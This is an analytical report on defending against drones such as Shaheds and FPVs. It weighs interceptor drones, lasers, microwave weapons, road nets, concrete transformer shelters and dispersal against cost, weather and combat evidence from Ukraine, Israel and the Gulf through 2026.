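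Phoenix, who commands drone operations for a National Guard unit called Lazar's Group, told Military Times that sensors, especially radar, are now the main obstacle. His unit builds its own control and video links to resist jamming. He considers cold batteries and tired night crews easier problems to solve.

Interceptor pilots can work in darkness with a thermal camera, although Russia has mounted infrared spotlights on the backs of some drones to blind the pilots of interceptors behind them. Fog and cloud are a bigger problem, and in October 2025 cloudy weather seriously weakened the defenses that depend on seeing the target. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* reports that a year later the Air Force spokesman, Yurii Ihnat, said fog made interceptions harder but also caused difficulties for Russia.

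### Automatic guidance

Automatic guidance could make the pilot's job easier, especially in head-on attacks, where the software would predict the incoming drone's path. Cherevashenko told Reuters that Ukraine had already intercepted drones head-on, sometimes with automated guidance and sometimes manually. He called the method the future of air defense but said it needed more work before large-scale use.

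Experience with the software has been mixed. In March 2026 Phoenix said that his pilots flew mostly by hand because AI features "sometimes" did not work. Skyfall added automatic terminal guidance to the P1-Sun Long in June and to the JetKiller in July, and the defense ministry announced its largely automated system that summer. These newer products may work better than the versions Phoenix knew, but cloud still blocks the cameras they rely on.

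### Interceptors and crews in the Gulf

The 2026 Iran war created sudden demand for interceptor drones outside Ukraine. Before an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, US officers had unsuccessfully urged commanders to deploy Ukrainian interceptors in the region, according to UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon Reportedly Ignored Calls to Use Ukrainian Interceptors*. Zelensky said that the United States asked for help on March 5 and that a Ukrainian team left the next day. President Donald Trump denied needing Ukraine's help.

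Ukraine soon had 228 people in Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Jordan, according to RMF24's *Sukces Ukraińców na Bliskim Wschodzie. Zestrzelili irańskie Shahedy*. They shot down several Iranian drones with Ukrainian interceptors, according to the BBC's Ukrainian service, cited in *Ukrainians have shot down several Iranian drones in Gulf states*. The public reports omit the number of launches and how many drones got past. They show that the interceptors can work away from Ukraine's sensor network, but not how well they would work in a mass attack on those countries.

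The news outlet 24 Канал, citing Business Insider, reported in July that US forces had made their first kill of an Iranian Shahed with Merops, an interceptor system already proven in Ukraine.

Gulf states also began buying interceptors. By late April the United Arab Emirates had secured exclusive rights in the Gulf to Skyfall's interceptors, ahead of Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026). A critical shortage of operators hampered the first deliveries, and the interceptors were not yet fully connected to the country's air defenses.

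## Lasers and high-power microwaves

Directed-energy weapons damage drones with radiation, so each shot uses electricity instead of an interceptor drone. Lasers burn through one target at a time. High-power microwaves disrupt the electronics of every drone in the beam, but only at short range.

### How a laser burns through a drone

A tracking camera follows the drone while a movable mirror keeps the laser beam on one spot. The beam heats that spot until the skin burns through or something behind it fails, and the time this takes is called the dwell time. Carmine Sky, a Ukrainian company, says its 4-kilowatt laser Blysk ("flash") needs a fraction of a second for a small FPV drone. A Shahed takes several seconds because its body has layers of different materials, including rubber, according to UA.News' *A laser designed to shoot down Russian Shahed drones* (2026).

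The smallest spot a laser can make gets wider with distance, which spreads the same power over a larger area. The intensity at the target is proportional to

*τ* × *P* × *D*² / *L*²,

where *P* is the beam power, *D* the width of the mirror, *L* the distance and *τ* the share of the light that gets through the air. Doubling the distance cuts the intensity to a quarter and makes the dwell time about four times as long. Israel's Iron Beam has a power of 100 kW and an advertised range of 10 km, compared with 1 km for Blysk. In clear air, 25 times the power would extend the range fivefold, and a mirror twice as wide would account for the rest.

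Fog reduces *τ*. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of a beam of light remains. If visibility is 1 km, a drone 1 km away receives about 5% of the beam, so a dwell time of 5 seconds becomes at least 100 seconds. A jet-powered Shahed flying at 500 km/h covers that kilometer in seven seconds.

The weapon also has to get rid of the heat it generates. Globes' *What happened to Iron Beam?* (2026) puts a laser's efficiency at about 30%, so a 100 kW beam needs about 330 kW of electricity and leaves about 230 kW of heat in the equipment. The crew has to pause firing if the cooling can't keep up. A battery-powered laser also has to recharge. Channel 24's *Пропалює Shahed за секунди* reports that a Chinese laser with paraffin cooling kept its beam on for half an hour.

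### How many drones one laser can engage in three minutes

A Shahed flying at 200 km/h straight toward a laser with a range of 10 km is within reach for three minutes. Suppose the dwell time is 5 seconds and the crew needs another 5 to confirm the result and lock on to the next drone. One laser can then engage 18 drones. If the laser can fire for only a limited total time before it overheats, the number is the smaller of

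*T* / (*d* + *s*) and *B* / *d*,

where *T* is the time window, *d* the dwell time, *s* the time to switch targets and *B* the available beam time. The table assumes that *T* is 180 seconds and *s* is 5.

| Share of the beam that reaches the drone | Dwell time | Drones engaged if cooling keeps up | Drones engaged with 60 seconds of beam time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 seconds | 18 | 12 |
| 50% | 10 seconds | 12 | 6 |
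| 20% | 25 seconds | 6 | 2 |

In practice, the dwell time would be longest at 10 km and shrink as the drones came closer. The numbers also include engagements that would fail.

A laser can engage far fewer drones if they fly faster. Jet-powered drones flying at 500 km/h are in range for 72 seconds, long enough for seven engagements. A laser with a range of 1 km has 18 seconds to engage a propeller-driven Shahed and seven seconds to engage a jet, so it could stop one drone from a group arriving together, or perhaps two if they are Shaheds.

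An expert quoted by Globes argues that a more powerful beam would solve the problem of engaging targets one after another, because each would take less time. But halving the dwell time in the example only raises the number of engagements from 18 to 24, since switching between targets still takes 5 seconds.

### How microwaves disable electronics

A high-power microwave weapon sends out intense pulses of radio energy. The drone's wiring picks up the energy as an antenna would, and the resulting voltages disrupt or destroy the chips that control its flight. Because microwaves act on the circuits themselves, they can in principle stop drones that jamming cannot, including those controlled through fiber-optic cable.

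A microwave beam 10 degrees wide is about 175 meters across at 1 km, so it can cover a tight group of drones and needs much less precise aiming than a laser. But its energy spreads over that whole area, so doubling the range takes four times the power. A wide beam can also hit friendly drones. New Atlas reports that operators of Leonidas, a microwave weapon made by the American company Epirus, can set up safety corridors for friendly aircraft, and that it can fire continuously without overheating.

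Short range is also a problem because the pulse does not destroy the warhead. If a Shahed loses control at a height of 500 meters while flying level at 200 km/h, it falls for about 10 seconds and travels another 560 meters, ignoring air resistance. A jet-powered drone flying at 500 km/h would travel 1.4 km from the same height. A microwave weapon with a range of 1 km, placed beside a power station, could disable such a drone without stopping it from hitting the station.

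### Tests in Britain and the United States

Britain's DragonFire laser destroyed aerial drones for the first time in a trial in the Hebrides, according to the Royal Navy's *Laser downs drones in successful trial of possible future naval weapon* (January 19, 2024). By then Britain had spent about £100 million on the laser over nearly a decade. In November 2025 the defence ministry announced that DragonFire had shot down high-speed drones at the same range. It also awarded the manufacturer, MBDA, a £316 million contract to supply the Royal Navy from 2027, according to Defence Equipment & Support's *Boost for Armed Forces as new laser weapon takes down high-speed drones*.

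Neither announcement gives the number of drones engaged. The targets' speed in the second trial is also unclear. The Aviationist's *DragonFire Laser Weapon Engages High Speed Drones in Latest Test* (2025) says they traveled at up to 650 km/h, while Defence Equipment & Support says only that they "can fly" that fast. If the drones were flying at full speed, the trial is good evidence that a laser can track a target as fast as the newest jet-powered Shaheds. It is weaker evidence that a laser can stop a mass attack, which would require many such engagements in a row.

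The best-known microwave test took place on August 26, 2025, at Camp Atterbury in Indiana. Epirus (2025) says Leonidas disabled all 61 drones flown in five scenarios, including 49 with a single pulse. Representatives of several US military services and foreign countries watched. Axios was the only news outlet there, and its *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) describes waves of drones falling from the sky.

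Witnesses watched the test, so it is hard to doubt that the drones fell, but the manufacturer organized it and chose the conditions. The 49 drones were quadcopters, according to Army Recognition's *US Army Demonstrates Epirus Leonidas Electromagnetic Weapon to Neutralize 49 Drones Simultaneously* (2025). They were close enough together for one pulse to reach them all. Shaheds that arrive 10 seconds apart at 200 km/h are more than 500 meters from one another, so a weapon with a range of about 1 km would usually have to stop them one or two at a time. It might still stop them quickly, since it doesn't need to stay aimed at each one for long.

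The US Army has its own microwave program based on Leonidas. In July 2025, Epirus announced a $43.55 million Army contract that includes two second-generation systems, Unmanned Airspace reports.

American lasers have also shot down drones outside test ranges. The Army used one against three drones linked to drug cartels along the southern US border on the nights of August 25 and 26, 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Ukrainian Laser Downs Russian Jet Drone In 'World First'* (2026). Arab News' *What cost-effective options do Gulf states have to counter the drone menace?* (2026) reports that the 60 kW HELIOS laser on the destroyer USS Preble shot down several drones during a deployment, but does not say whether they were hostile or practice targets.

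### Israel's lasers in combat

Israel has the best-documented combat record. In the fall of 2024, its lasers shot down about 40 Hezbollah drones, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). The weapons were prototypes, and JNS describes the system as smaller than Iron Beam. The government revealed their use only in May 2025, when the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Scores of Enemy Threats Intercepted by High Power Lasers* (2025) credited them with "scores" of interceptions. These accounts do not include how many attempts failed, so they establish that the lasers worked in combat but not how reliably.

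Iron Beam itself has done much less. The ministry declared it operational in September 2025, and the manufacturer Rafael delivered the first system in December. Months later, Ynet's *Iron Beam delivered to IDF, but ‘game-changing’ laser shield remains offline* reported, citing a senior defense official, that this was still the only system the military had received and that it was not yet operational.

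On March 2, 2026, during Israel's war with Iran and Hezbollah, Ynet's *Video appears to show first combat use of Israel’s Iron Beam* reported on social media footage of what looked like a laser shooting down a Hezbollah drone near the northern town of Shlomi. Ten days later, the Israeli military said that it had not used Iron Beam in the war and that the system was not ready for regular use, according to The Jerusalem Post. The footage may show a different laser or no laser at all.

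There were many targets. Hezbollah launched 89 waves of attacks on March 6 and 7 alone, and drones made up about 32% of what it fired, according to figures JNS cites from the Alma Center, an Israeli research organization.

On May 1 the Israeli Air Force said instead that it had used Iron Beam "less" because it needed 14 batteries to make a significant difference. This does not fit well with the March statement that the military had not used it at all, but by either account Iron Beam did not play a major role. If each battery has one laser with a range of 10 km, 14 would cover at most about 4,400 square kilometers, or a fifth of Israel, and could protect selected cities and stretches of border.

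Israel also sent a version of Iron Beam to the United Arab Emirates during the war, according to a Financial Times report cited by All Israel News. UA.News' *Iron Beam to be more widely integrated into Israel’s air defense* (2026) reports that by November, Israeli sources expected wider use at home by the end of the year, but thought Iron Beam might take several more years to replace the Iron Dome missile system as the main short-range defense.

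### Ukraine's laser and a jet-powered Shahed

Ukraine first publicly claimed to have a laser weapon in December 2024, when Vadym Sukharevskyi, then commander of its drone forces, said a laser called Tryzub could shoot down aircraft at altitudes above 2 km, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine uses Tryzub laser weapon capable of shooting down aircraft* (2024). TechRadar's *Ukraine is now using lasers to kill drones* (2026) found no independently verified interception by Tryzub. The company Celebra Tech later gave shorter ranges of 1,500 meters against reconnaissance drones and 800 to 900 meters against FPV drones.

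Carmine Sky put the Blysk laser on duty in Kyiv in early November 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine deploys experimental laser air defense system in Kyiv* cites the company as saying that cloud and fog kept the laser from engaging anything in its first days. On November 25, presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov announced that it had shot down a jet-powered Geran near a critical infrastructure site. He published a 21-second video in which the beam appears to stay on the drone until it falls and explodes.

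The laser's interception involved only one drone, and *Ukrainian combat laser intercepts Russian jet-powered drone for first time* (The Kyiv Independent) reports that Beskrestnov himself said it was "too early to talk about serial production". Brave1, the state-backed defense technology group that funded the work, told AFP that laser air defense was still experimental and that at least seven Ukrainian teams were working on it, according to *Ukraine says laser downs Russian drone for first time* (The Times of Israel, 2026). The interception is still informative because a laser with a 1 km range has only a few seconds to engage a jet-powered drone.

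The Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta claimed two days later that a Geran had found the laser by its beam and destroyed it along with its crew. Sergei Chemezov, who heads the Russian state defense company Rostec, said on November 24 that one Russian laser near the border had shot down about 1,000 drones in two months. Freedom Bunker, which relays both claims, cites no independent confirmation of either. Chemezov's figure is about 25 times Israel's total for 2024, so it needs much stronger evidence than his statement.

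### Cheap shots from expensive weapons

The low price per shot is plausible. Five seconds of a 100 kW beam takes less than half a kilowatt-hour of electricity, which costs a few cents in most countries. Published prices are higher, at about $3.50 for Iron Beam and up to £10 for DragonFire, but still tiny compared with the price of a missile.

Per-shot cost figures leave out the price of the weapon. Israel Headline News, summarizing Globes, puts an Iron Beam unit at tens of millions of shekels, or at least several million dollars. Ukraine's Sunray, a laser that fits in a car trunk, should cost a few hundred thousand dollars, according to BGR's *Ukraine Is Testing A Laser To Shoot Down Enemy Aircraft* (2026). In a test reported in February 2026, it brought down one small drone from a few hundred yards away.

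The price per kill therefore depends on how many drones each laser shoots down before it wears out or the enemy destroys it. To match the Sting interceptor's cost of just under $10,000 per kill, a $300,000 laser would have to shoot down about 30 drones and a $10 million laser about 1,000, before counting crews, radar and repairs. A laser that replaces Patriot missiles at over $3 million each would pay for itself after a few kills.

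Short range also increases the number of lasers needed. A ring 15 km from a city's center is about 94 km long. Covering it once would take at least 47 lasers with a range of 1 km, or five with a range of 10 km. Forty-seven lasers at $300,000 each would cost about $14 million, which a capital city could afford, but in a concentrated attack most of the drones would pass within range of only one or two of them.

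Clouds can make every laser in the defensive ring unusable at once. Asia Times reports that cloud or rain can cut Iron Beam's range almost to zero, and that bad weather has limited some laser operations in northern Israel. Carmine Sky says fog can also reduce the effective range of its machine-gun turrets from about 2 km to 500 meters, but a radar-guided gun or missile can still fire. Lasers also need a clear line of sight, so a drone flying low behind buildings may be exposed for only part of its approach.

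### Evidence from a mass attack

The one drone credited to Blysk is negligible beside the 871 jet-powered Shaheds that Ukraine stopped in the last full week of November. Records from a laser crew during a large attack would be much more useful, especially if they listed every drone that came within range, the time spent on each and which ones got away. If a laser repeatedly stopped ten or more drones within a few minutes, that would show it can add substantially to a local defense. The records would have to cover a whole winter, including the nights when the crew could not fire.

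High-power microwave weapons still need an independent test against drones the size and speed of a Shahed, with published data on the distances at which the drones were disabled and where they came down. The test should include drones with shielded electronics, because attackers could add shielding if microwave weapons became common.

If directed-energy weapons were having a large effect, national figures would eventually show it. To account for a tenth of the roughly 7,100 long-range drones that Ukraine stopped in October 2026, they would have needed to stop about 710, or 23 a day. Changes in Russian tactics, such as routes that avoid the lasers or heavier attacks on cloudy nights, would also be a sign.

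## Nets, cages, shelters and dispersal

Passive protection works at night and in fog, and it doesn't depend on anyone reacting in time. But a barrier that stops a small FPV drone may do almost nothing against a Shahed, which is far heavier and carries a much larger warhead.

### What a barrier has to withstand

A net over a road stops a small drone by tangling its propellers. The drone then either hangs until its battery dies or explodes a few meters above the traffic. A 3 kg FPV drone flying at 60 km/h has about 400 joules of kinetic energy. A 200 kg Shahed flying at 200 km/h has about 310,000 joules and would tear through a fishing net.

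Stronger barriers set off the warhead before it reaches the target. The distance at which a blast falls to a given peak pressure grows with the cube root of the explosive's weight:

*d*₂ / *d*₁ = (*W*₂ / *W*₁)^(1/3)

The distance at which a blast produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the charge's mass. The older Shahed-136 typically carries a 50 kg charge, 33 times as heavy as the 1.5 kg that a common FPV drone can carry, so the same pressure reaches about 3.2 times as far. If 2 meters of space protects a machine from the FPV drone, it needs more than 6 meters against the Shahed. A large warhead also throws heavier fragments, so engineers add concrete. UNN's *Russia strikes the same targets with "Shaheds" up to 20 times* reports that Russia doubled the power of its drones' warheads, which by the cube-root rule increases the necessary distance by only 26%.

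Many FPV drones carry a shaped charge, which squeezes a metal lining into a narrow jet that pierces armor. A cage on an armored vehicle can weaken the jet by setting off the charge farther from the armor, because the jet breaks up as it travels. A cage too close to the armor may make little difference.

| Measure | How it reduces damage | Against an FPV drone | Against a Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
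| Road net | Catches the drone or sets it off above the road | Works while the net is intact | Almost no effect |
| Vehicle cage | Sets off the warhead away from the armor | Reduces the damage from many hits | Little effect |
| Sandbags and gabions (baskets of earth or stone) | Stop fragments | Help with near misses | Help with near misses |
| Screen and concrete shell | The screen sets off the warhead and the concrete takes the blast | Should stop it | Has survived repeated hits |
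| Decoys | Draw attacks away from real targets | Work if the pilot is fooled | Work if the planner is fooled before launch |
| Dispersal | Leaves less within reach of one explosion | Works, but each small group is still a target | Works well if the groups are far enough apart |

### Roads under nets

Ukraine's State Special Transport Service, a corps of military engineers, began putting nets over roads in April 2025. It covered 534 km that year (*Defense Ministry says over 534 km of anti-drone protection installed in 2025*, 2026) and more than 1,640 km in the first ten months of 2026 (UA.News, *Anti-drone nets have already been installed along more than 1,640 km*, 2026). The total has since passed 2,200 km (UNN, *More than 2,200 km of anti-drone protection has been installed*).

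In February 2026, Ukrainian Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov promised anti-drone protection for another 4,000 km of roads by the end of the year, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Ukraine to equip another 4,000 km of roads with anti-drone protection*. By the end of October, engineers had completed about 41% of that. Fedorov also said the pace had reached 12 km a day in February. The ministry's total for that month was 125 km, or 4.5 km a day, so 12 km probably describes the best days. The average in October was 2.8 km a day.

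Maintenance takes up much of the effort. In February the engineers restored 55 km of damaged structures, almost a third of that month's netting work. UNITED24 Media's *The last thing standing between civilians and Russian FPV drones* reports that Russian forces try to burn holes in the nets and that soldiers still advise drivers to go faster. Bowles, in *Anti-Drone Nets*, adds that glide bombs tear the nets open, that the nets need gaps for access to roadside houses, and that headlights reflecting off the mesh can dazzle drivers at night.

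The nets are often secondhand. In *These nets used to catch fish. Now they're catching Russian drones*, Vlasova, Butenko and Lister (2026) describe light Dutch tulip nets that can stop FPV drones and quadcopters, and stronger fishing nets that cover tanks and artillery. One Dutch volunteer group says it has sent more than 8,000 tons of nets.

Published costs differ widely. In *Drones hunt anything that moves near front* (Euromaidan Press), a regional official put the cost in the Kherson region at about $40,000 per kilometer. *Ukraine plans anti-drone protection for 600 km of frontline roads, official says* (Kyiv Independent) reports a budget of $300 million for 600 km, or $500,000 per kilometer. Local prices are unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference, so the two figures probably cover different structures.

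Evidence that the nets reduce losses is mostly anecdotal. In Meduza's *Lines of defense* (2025), a Ukrainian army spokesperson said that successful attacks on netted routes drop "significantly" but gave no numbers. *Trucks were simply burning on the road* (2026), from the Ukrainian military's news outlet ArmyInform, claims "high effectiveness" on the grounds that the nets have caught more than one drone. It adds that nets stop fiber-optic drones, which jammers cannot stop.

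A proper test of road nets would need the number of vehicles, drone attacks and hits on each stretch of road, week by week. Engineers presumably cover the most dangerous roads first, so simply comparing netted roads with bare ones would make the nets look less useful than they are. Because Ukraine has built its nets slowly, neighboring stretches may have received them a few weeks apart, which would let analysts compare those stretches under similar conditions. Analysts would also have to count losses along the whole route, since Russian pilots may wait for trucks where the net ends.

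Both armies consider nets worth the trouble. Russia's defense ministry claimed in August 2026 that it had netted 200 km of roads in the part of the Kherson region it holds, according to Звезда's *Инженеры повесили более 200 км антидроновых сетей в Херсонской области*.

Near the front, however, nets were becoming less useful by the autumn. Militarnyi's *From Nets to Tunnels* (2026) reports that newer Russian drones could get past them, and that Ukraine's 93rd Brigade had begun using tunnels to reach its positions. Elsewhere, soldiers were leaving their vehicles and walking dozens of kilometers.

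### Civilians in Kherson

Kherson lies just across the Dnipro River from Russian troops, whose FPV pilots hunt civilians in its streets. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside Russia's everyday manhunt of Ukrainians in Kherson* describes a continuous tunnel of nets over the highway from Mykolaiv, with a traffic light at the entrance to warn drivers of drones. Wider mesh on the sides catches FPV drones, and denser netting on the roof also stops small bombs. In the city, nets hang over shopping streets and hospital courtyards, and concrete shelters stand beside bus stops.

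Olha Maliarchuk, an official in the regional administration, said that Russia had largely given up trying to get through the highway tunnel. If she is right, the nets also deterred attacks, and counting only the drones caught in them understates their effect. But her administration runs the netting program, and she gave no attack figures.

Casualty figures for the region are inconclusive. Governor Oleksandr Prokudin said that Russia used 97,000 strike drones against the region in 2025, that defenders destroyed 93,000, and that drone attacks killed 130 people and injured 1,195 (*Three-level system of protection against Russian drones has been created*). That is roughly one casualty for every three drones that got through. Tochnyi, an open-source research group, recorded 3,152 civilian casualties there that year, including 332 deaths, but its total may include casualties from other weapons.

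Attacks then increased to as many as 6,500 drone strikes a week by October 2026, according to Mukhina's *Russia used everything but nuclear weapons against civilians in Ukraine's Kherson Oblast* (2026). That is about 3.5 times the 2025 average implied by Prokudin's figures. In September, Russian attacks killed or injured around 20 people a day, according to local officials in ABC News' *The basement saved me* (2026), up from about nine a day in Tochnyi's count for 2025. Casualties therefore seem to have risen more slowly than drone attacks, which is consistent with improved protection. But 6,500 is a peak, the casualty counts come from different sources, and jamming also stops many drones, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the nets.

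### Cages on vehicles

Vehicle crews first added cages and metal spines, and more recently nets. Axe (2026), in *Meet Russia's latest anti-drone armor*, writes that Russian vehicles now carry green nylon nets, which may give them "a few minutes", and that Ukrainians are willing to copy every such attempt.

A few extra minutes can be enough to deliver troops. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's MaxxPro trucks drop troops in 20 seconds* describes an armored truck that stopped briefly at the front and took at least one drone hit as it sped away, but whose crew survived. The case is better evidence for thick armor and speed than for cages.

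The best available figure is still Watling's, that suitably modified vehicles can survive 10 to 15 FPV hits. It does not measure how often they survive that many. A record that did would have to include vehicles that burned after the first hit, as well as unmodified vehicles on the same missions.

Extra protection also makes a vehicle heavier and easier to see. Forty square meters of steel plate 5 mm thick weighs about 1.6 tonnes without supports, which strains the engine and suspension. A large outer shell can block the crew's view and keep a tank's turret from turning. Nylon nets are much lighter than steel but burn and tear more easily.

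### Concrete around transformers

Ukraine uses passive protection most systematically in its power grid. Engineers concentrate on autotransformers, which are difficult to replace and link parts of the grid that run at different high voltages. After the first mass attacks on the grid in 2022, the government defined three levels of protection. The table draws on *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025), an investigation by Business Censor, with costs converted at about 43 hryvnias to the dollar.

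| Level | Structure | What it should withstand | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Sandbags and gabions | Fragments and near misses | No reliable figure |
| II | Reinforced concrete around a transformer | Direct hits by attack drones, and missile fragments | About $2.8 million on average for the grid operator Ukrenergo, and $5–12 million for the state Restoration Agency |
| III | Large permanent structures over key equipment | Direct hits by some missiles | About $105 million per substation |

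In one attack, Level I protection worked when missiles landed at least 30 to 40 meters from the equipment, which remained intact behind gabions, an expert said in Ukrinform's *Physical protection systems at energy facilities “performed effectively” on Friday*.

Level II has the strongest record. Oleksandr Kharchenko, who heads a Ukrainian energy research center, said that by October 15, 2025, Russia had destroyed only one autotransformer across 74 protected facilities, with a direct hit from a heavy missile. Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025) reports this as a 98% success rate. The "facilities" are probably individual transformers, since a parliamentary commission counted 69 connected inside their shelters that month and five more being connected. The 98% is the share of transformers that survived, not the share of hits that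 the concrete withstood, and Russia may never have hit some of them.

Kharchenko described one site whose defenses took 13 hits in a single attack and kept working. In January 2026 Energy Minister Denys Shmyhal said that some concrete shells had withstood up to 20 Shahed hits (RBC-Ukraine's *Concrete sarcophagi protect transformers even after 20 Shahed hits* (2026)). Business Censor reports that Russia destroyed several transformers in the second half of 2024 at sites where Level II was unfinished. Those sites are the closest thing to a comparison group, but nobody can calculate how much the concrete helped without the number of hits at finished and unfinished sites.

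Level III protection proved too expensive. Kharchenko said that protecting one substation this way costs three or four times as much as the equipment inside, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine's energy vulnerability*. He preferred to spend the money on spare equipment. By October 2025 the Restoration Agency had not finished any Level III structures, and signed no new contracts for them in 2025 or 2026, according to Sereda, in *Ukraine has not concluded any new agreements to protect its energy sector*.

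Corruption and high prices also slowed the work. The parliamentary commission found that the agency paid three to four times the market price. Anti-corruption investigators released recordings in which suspects discussed raising kickbacks on shelters at nuclear power plants from 10% to 15%.

Shmyhal argued that a Level II shelter costs less than one Patriot missile, and that it takes two or three Patriots to stop a ballistic missile aimed at a transformer. This comparison overstates the shelter's value, because engineers do not design Level II shelters to survive a direct hit from a powerful missile. The argument is much stronger for Shaheds, since one shelter can survive repeated attacks.

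### Power cuts despite the shelters

When Shmyhal praised the shelters in January 2026, Kyiv was under emergency power cuts, and some residents had been without heating for nearly a week. A substation can occupy dozens of hectares, and the concrete protects only its most valuable machines. Power plants are even harder to cover. The head of the Restoration Agency estimated that enclosing one large thermal plant would take about five years.

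Russia has increasingly attacked the unprotected equipment. Ivan Yuryk, a member of Ukrenergo's management board, said that because the autotransformers were well protected, Russia was using cluster warheads against switches, relays and other equipment spread over large areas. Crews can often repair much of the damage from an ordinary strike in two or three hours, but damage from these attacks takes far longer to repair, according to Focus's *РФ переходить до "килимових" ударів* (2026). In November, Ukrenergo said that repeat strikes with jet-powered drones and ballistic missiles were destroying equipment before crews had finished repairing it (LB.ua's *Вирва розміром з будинок* (2026)).

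On October 14, 2026, Russia fired 39 ballistic missiles and more than 120 drones at energy sites, damaging 26 parts of the power grid and cutting power to at least 600,000 customers, according to UA.News' *The October 14 attack on energy sector was one of most massive* (2026). Two weeks later, Shmyhal reported that Russia had damaged more than 800 pieces of energy equipment since September, about 350 of them beyond repair. By then, 235 transformers had Level II protection, and a ballistic missile had hit a protected site only once in six months (h.ua's *З вересня Росія завдала понад 350 ударів по українській енергетиці* (2026)).

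The shelters have therefore probably served their purpose of saving the machines that take longest to replace, but they have not prevented blackouts. Coverage is also incomplete. In November the member of parliament Serhii Nahorniak said that only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers had concrete protection, according to Texty's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026). Shmyhal had said in January that virtually every substation had it. Both statements could be true if many substations have one transformer under concrete and others in the open.

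### Operation Spiderweb and parked aircraft

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's Security Service attacked Russian bombers at several air bases with small drones smuggled near the bases in trucks. It named the raid Operation Spiderweb and said that 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft. US officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. By the US estimate, Russia lost about one aircraft for every 12 drones.

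The bombers were parked in the open. One base, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 km from Ukraine, and Russia had relied on that distance for protection. A parked bomber is an easy target for a small warhead because it has a thin skin and fuel tanks in its wings. A concrete shelter would have kept most such drones away from the aircraft, though the raid offers no direct comparison with sheltered bombers.

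Russia had already begun building shelters for fighters at bases nearer Ukraine. Bombers need much larger ones, since a Tu-95 has a wingspan of about 50 meters, more than three times that of a typical fighter. After the raid Russia moved some bombers to the Far East, which made them harder to reach but lengthened their flights to Ukraine. Many NATO bases in Europe still have concrete fighter shelters from the Cold War, but tankers and early-warning aircraft do not fit inside.

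Spreading aircraft over more bases reduces what one raid can destroy. But each base then needs its own fuel, guards, mechanics and spare parts, and a damaged aircraft may have to wait for a specialist who is somewhere else.

### Small positions and decoys at the front

Ukrainian infantry have gone furthest with dispersal. *Fortification for Drone Warfare* (ICDS, 2025), a brief written by a Ukrainian security center and published by an Estonian think tank, recommends replacing strongpoints for 30 to 100 or more soldiers with positions for three to eight. Each position needs a solid roof, several hidden exits and alternate positions nearby. Combat commanders recommend that at least half of all positions be decoys. The brief cites the battle for Avdiivka, where heavily fortified Ukrainian positions fell after systematic attacks by drones, artillery and glide bombs.

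Suppose 120 soldiers occupy four strongpoints of 30. Four accurate strikes can reach all of them. If the same soldiers occupy 24 positions of five, ten strikes reach at most 50 people. Add 24 decoys that the attacker can't tell from real positions, and ten strikes reach about 25 on average. The advantage shrinks if the attacker has enough drones to strike all 48 sites, but the attacker then has to find them all and use half of those drones on decoys.

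Dispersal makes soldiers harder to supply. Four strongpoints need four deliveries, while 24 positions need 24. If the enemy hits 5% of deliveries, the army loses an average of 1.2 delivery teams in each round of supply instead of 0.2. Evacuating the wounded and relieving tired troops exposes people in the same way, so ICDS wants positions where soldiers can live for long periods. Officers also have more positions to keep track of, and each has fewer soldiers who can help a neighbor.

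Thin lines also let attackers through. Watling says Russian soldiers in groups of two to five slip close to Ukrainian positions, disrupt supplies and draw out the drone crews that search for them. He attributes the line's weakness largely to Ukraine's shortage of infantry, and dispersal spreads those few soldiers even more thinly. ICDS accepts that defenders need surveillance and a quick response to cover the gaps, and warns that fortifications without them can become traps. It also doubts that a country with little depth behind its border could copy Ukraine's layout, which spreads the defenses over 25 to 40 km.

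## Cost and stocks in the Gulf, Israel and the Red Sea

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop a drone divided by what the attacker spent on it. The table compares three ways of stopping a $35,000 Shahed. The Patriot price is the US Army's budget figure for the latest missile, $3.8 million, as reported by the American radio station WHMI. The interceptor drone is a Sting, with a success rate of 24% per launch, as implied by Syrskyi's figures for February 2026.

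| Weapon | Price of one | Shots per kill | Cost per kill | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3.8 million | 1–2 | $3.8–7.6 million | 109–217 |
| Guided rocket (APKWS II) | $30,000 | 1–2 (assumed) | $30,000–60,000 | 0.9–1.7 |
| Interceptor drone | $2,300 | About 4 | About $9,600 | 0.3 |

These costs leave out radars, crews and the flying time of the jet that fires the rocket.

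A defender can have a terrible ratio and still be right to fire, because the ratio ignores what the drone would have hit. Firing makes sense if

*p* × *V* > *C* + *R*,

where *p* is the chance that the shot stops the drone, *V* the damage the drone would otherwise do, *C* the price of the munition, and *R* what the defender loses by not having it later. Two Patriots with a 95% chance of saving a $50 million gas plant are well worth $7.6 million. But if the battery then has nothing left for a ballistic missile, *R* could be far larger than the price. An interceptor drone has a small *R* as long as factories keep up, since it cannot stop a ballistic missile anyway.

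Kelly Grieco, an air power expert at the Stimson Center, estimated that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) spent $1.45–2.28 billion stopping Iran's attacks in the first two days of the 2026 war, while Iran spent $177–360 million, according to Middle East Eye's *Iranian drones cost a fraction of air defences* (2026). For drones alone, she estimated that the UAE spent 20 to 28 times as much as Iran. The UAE was wealthy enough to afford this for a while. A person familiar with its search for interceptors said "the coffers are completely open," according to The Irish Times' *How shrinking weapons stockpiles could affect the Iran conflict* (2026).

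Missile factories could not keep up with the drone attacks. Lockheed Martin made 620 of the latest Patriot missiles in 2025, while Ukraine made 100,000 interceptor drones. The UAE detected 1,422 drones between March 1 and 8, according to *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Firing one Patriot at each would have used more than two years of production at the 2025 rate.

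### The Gulf states' tallies

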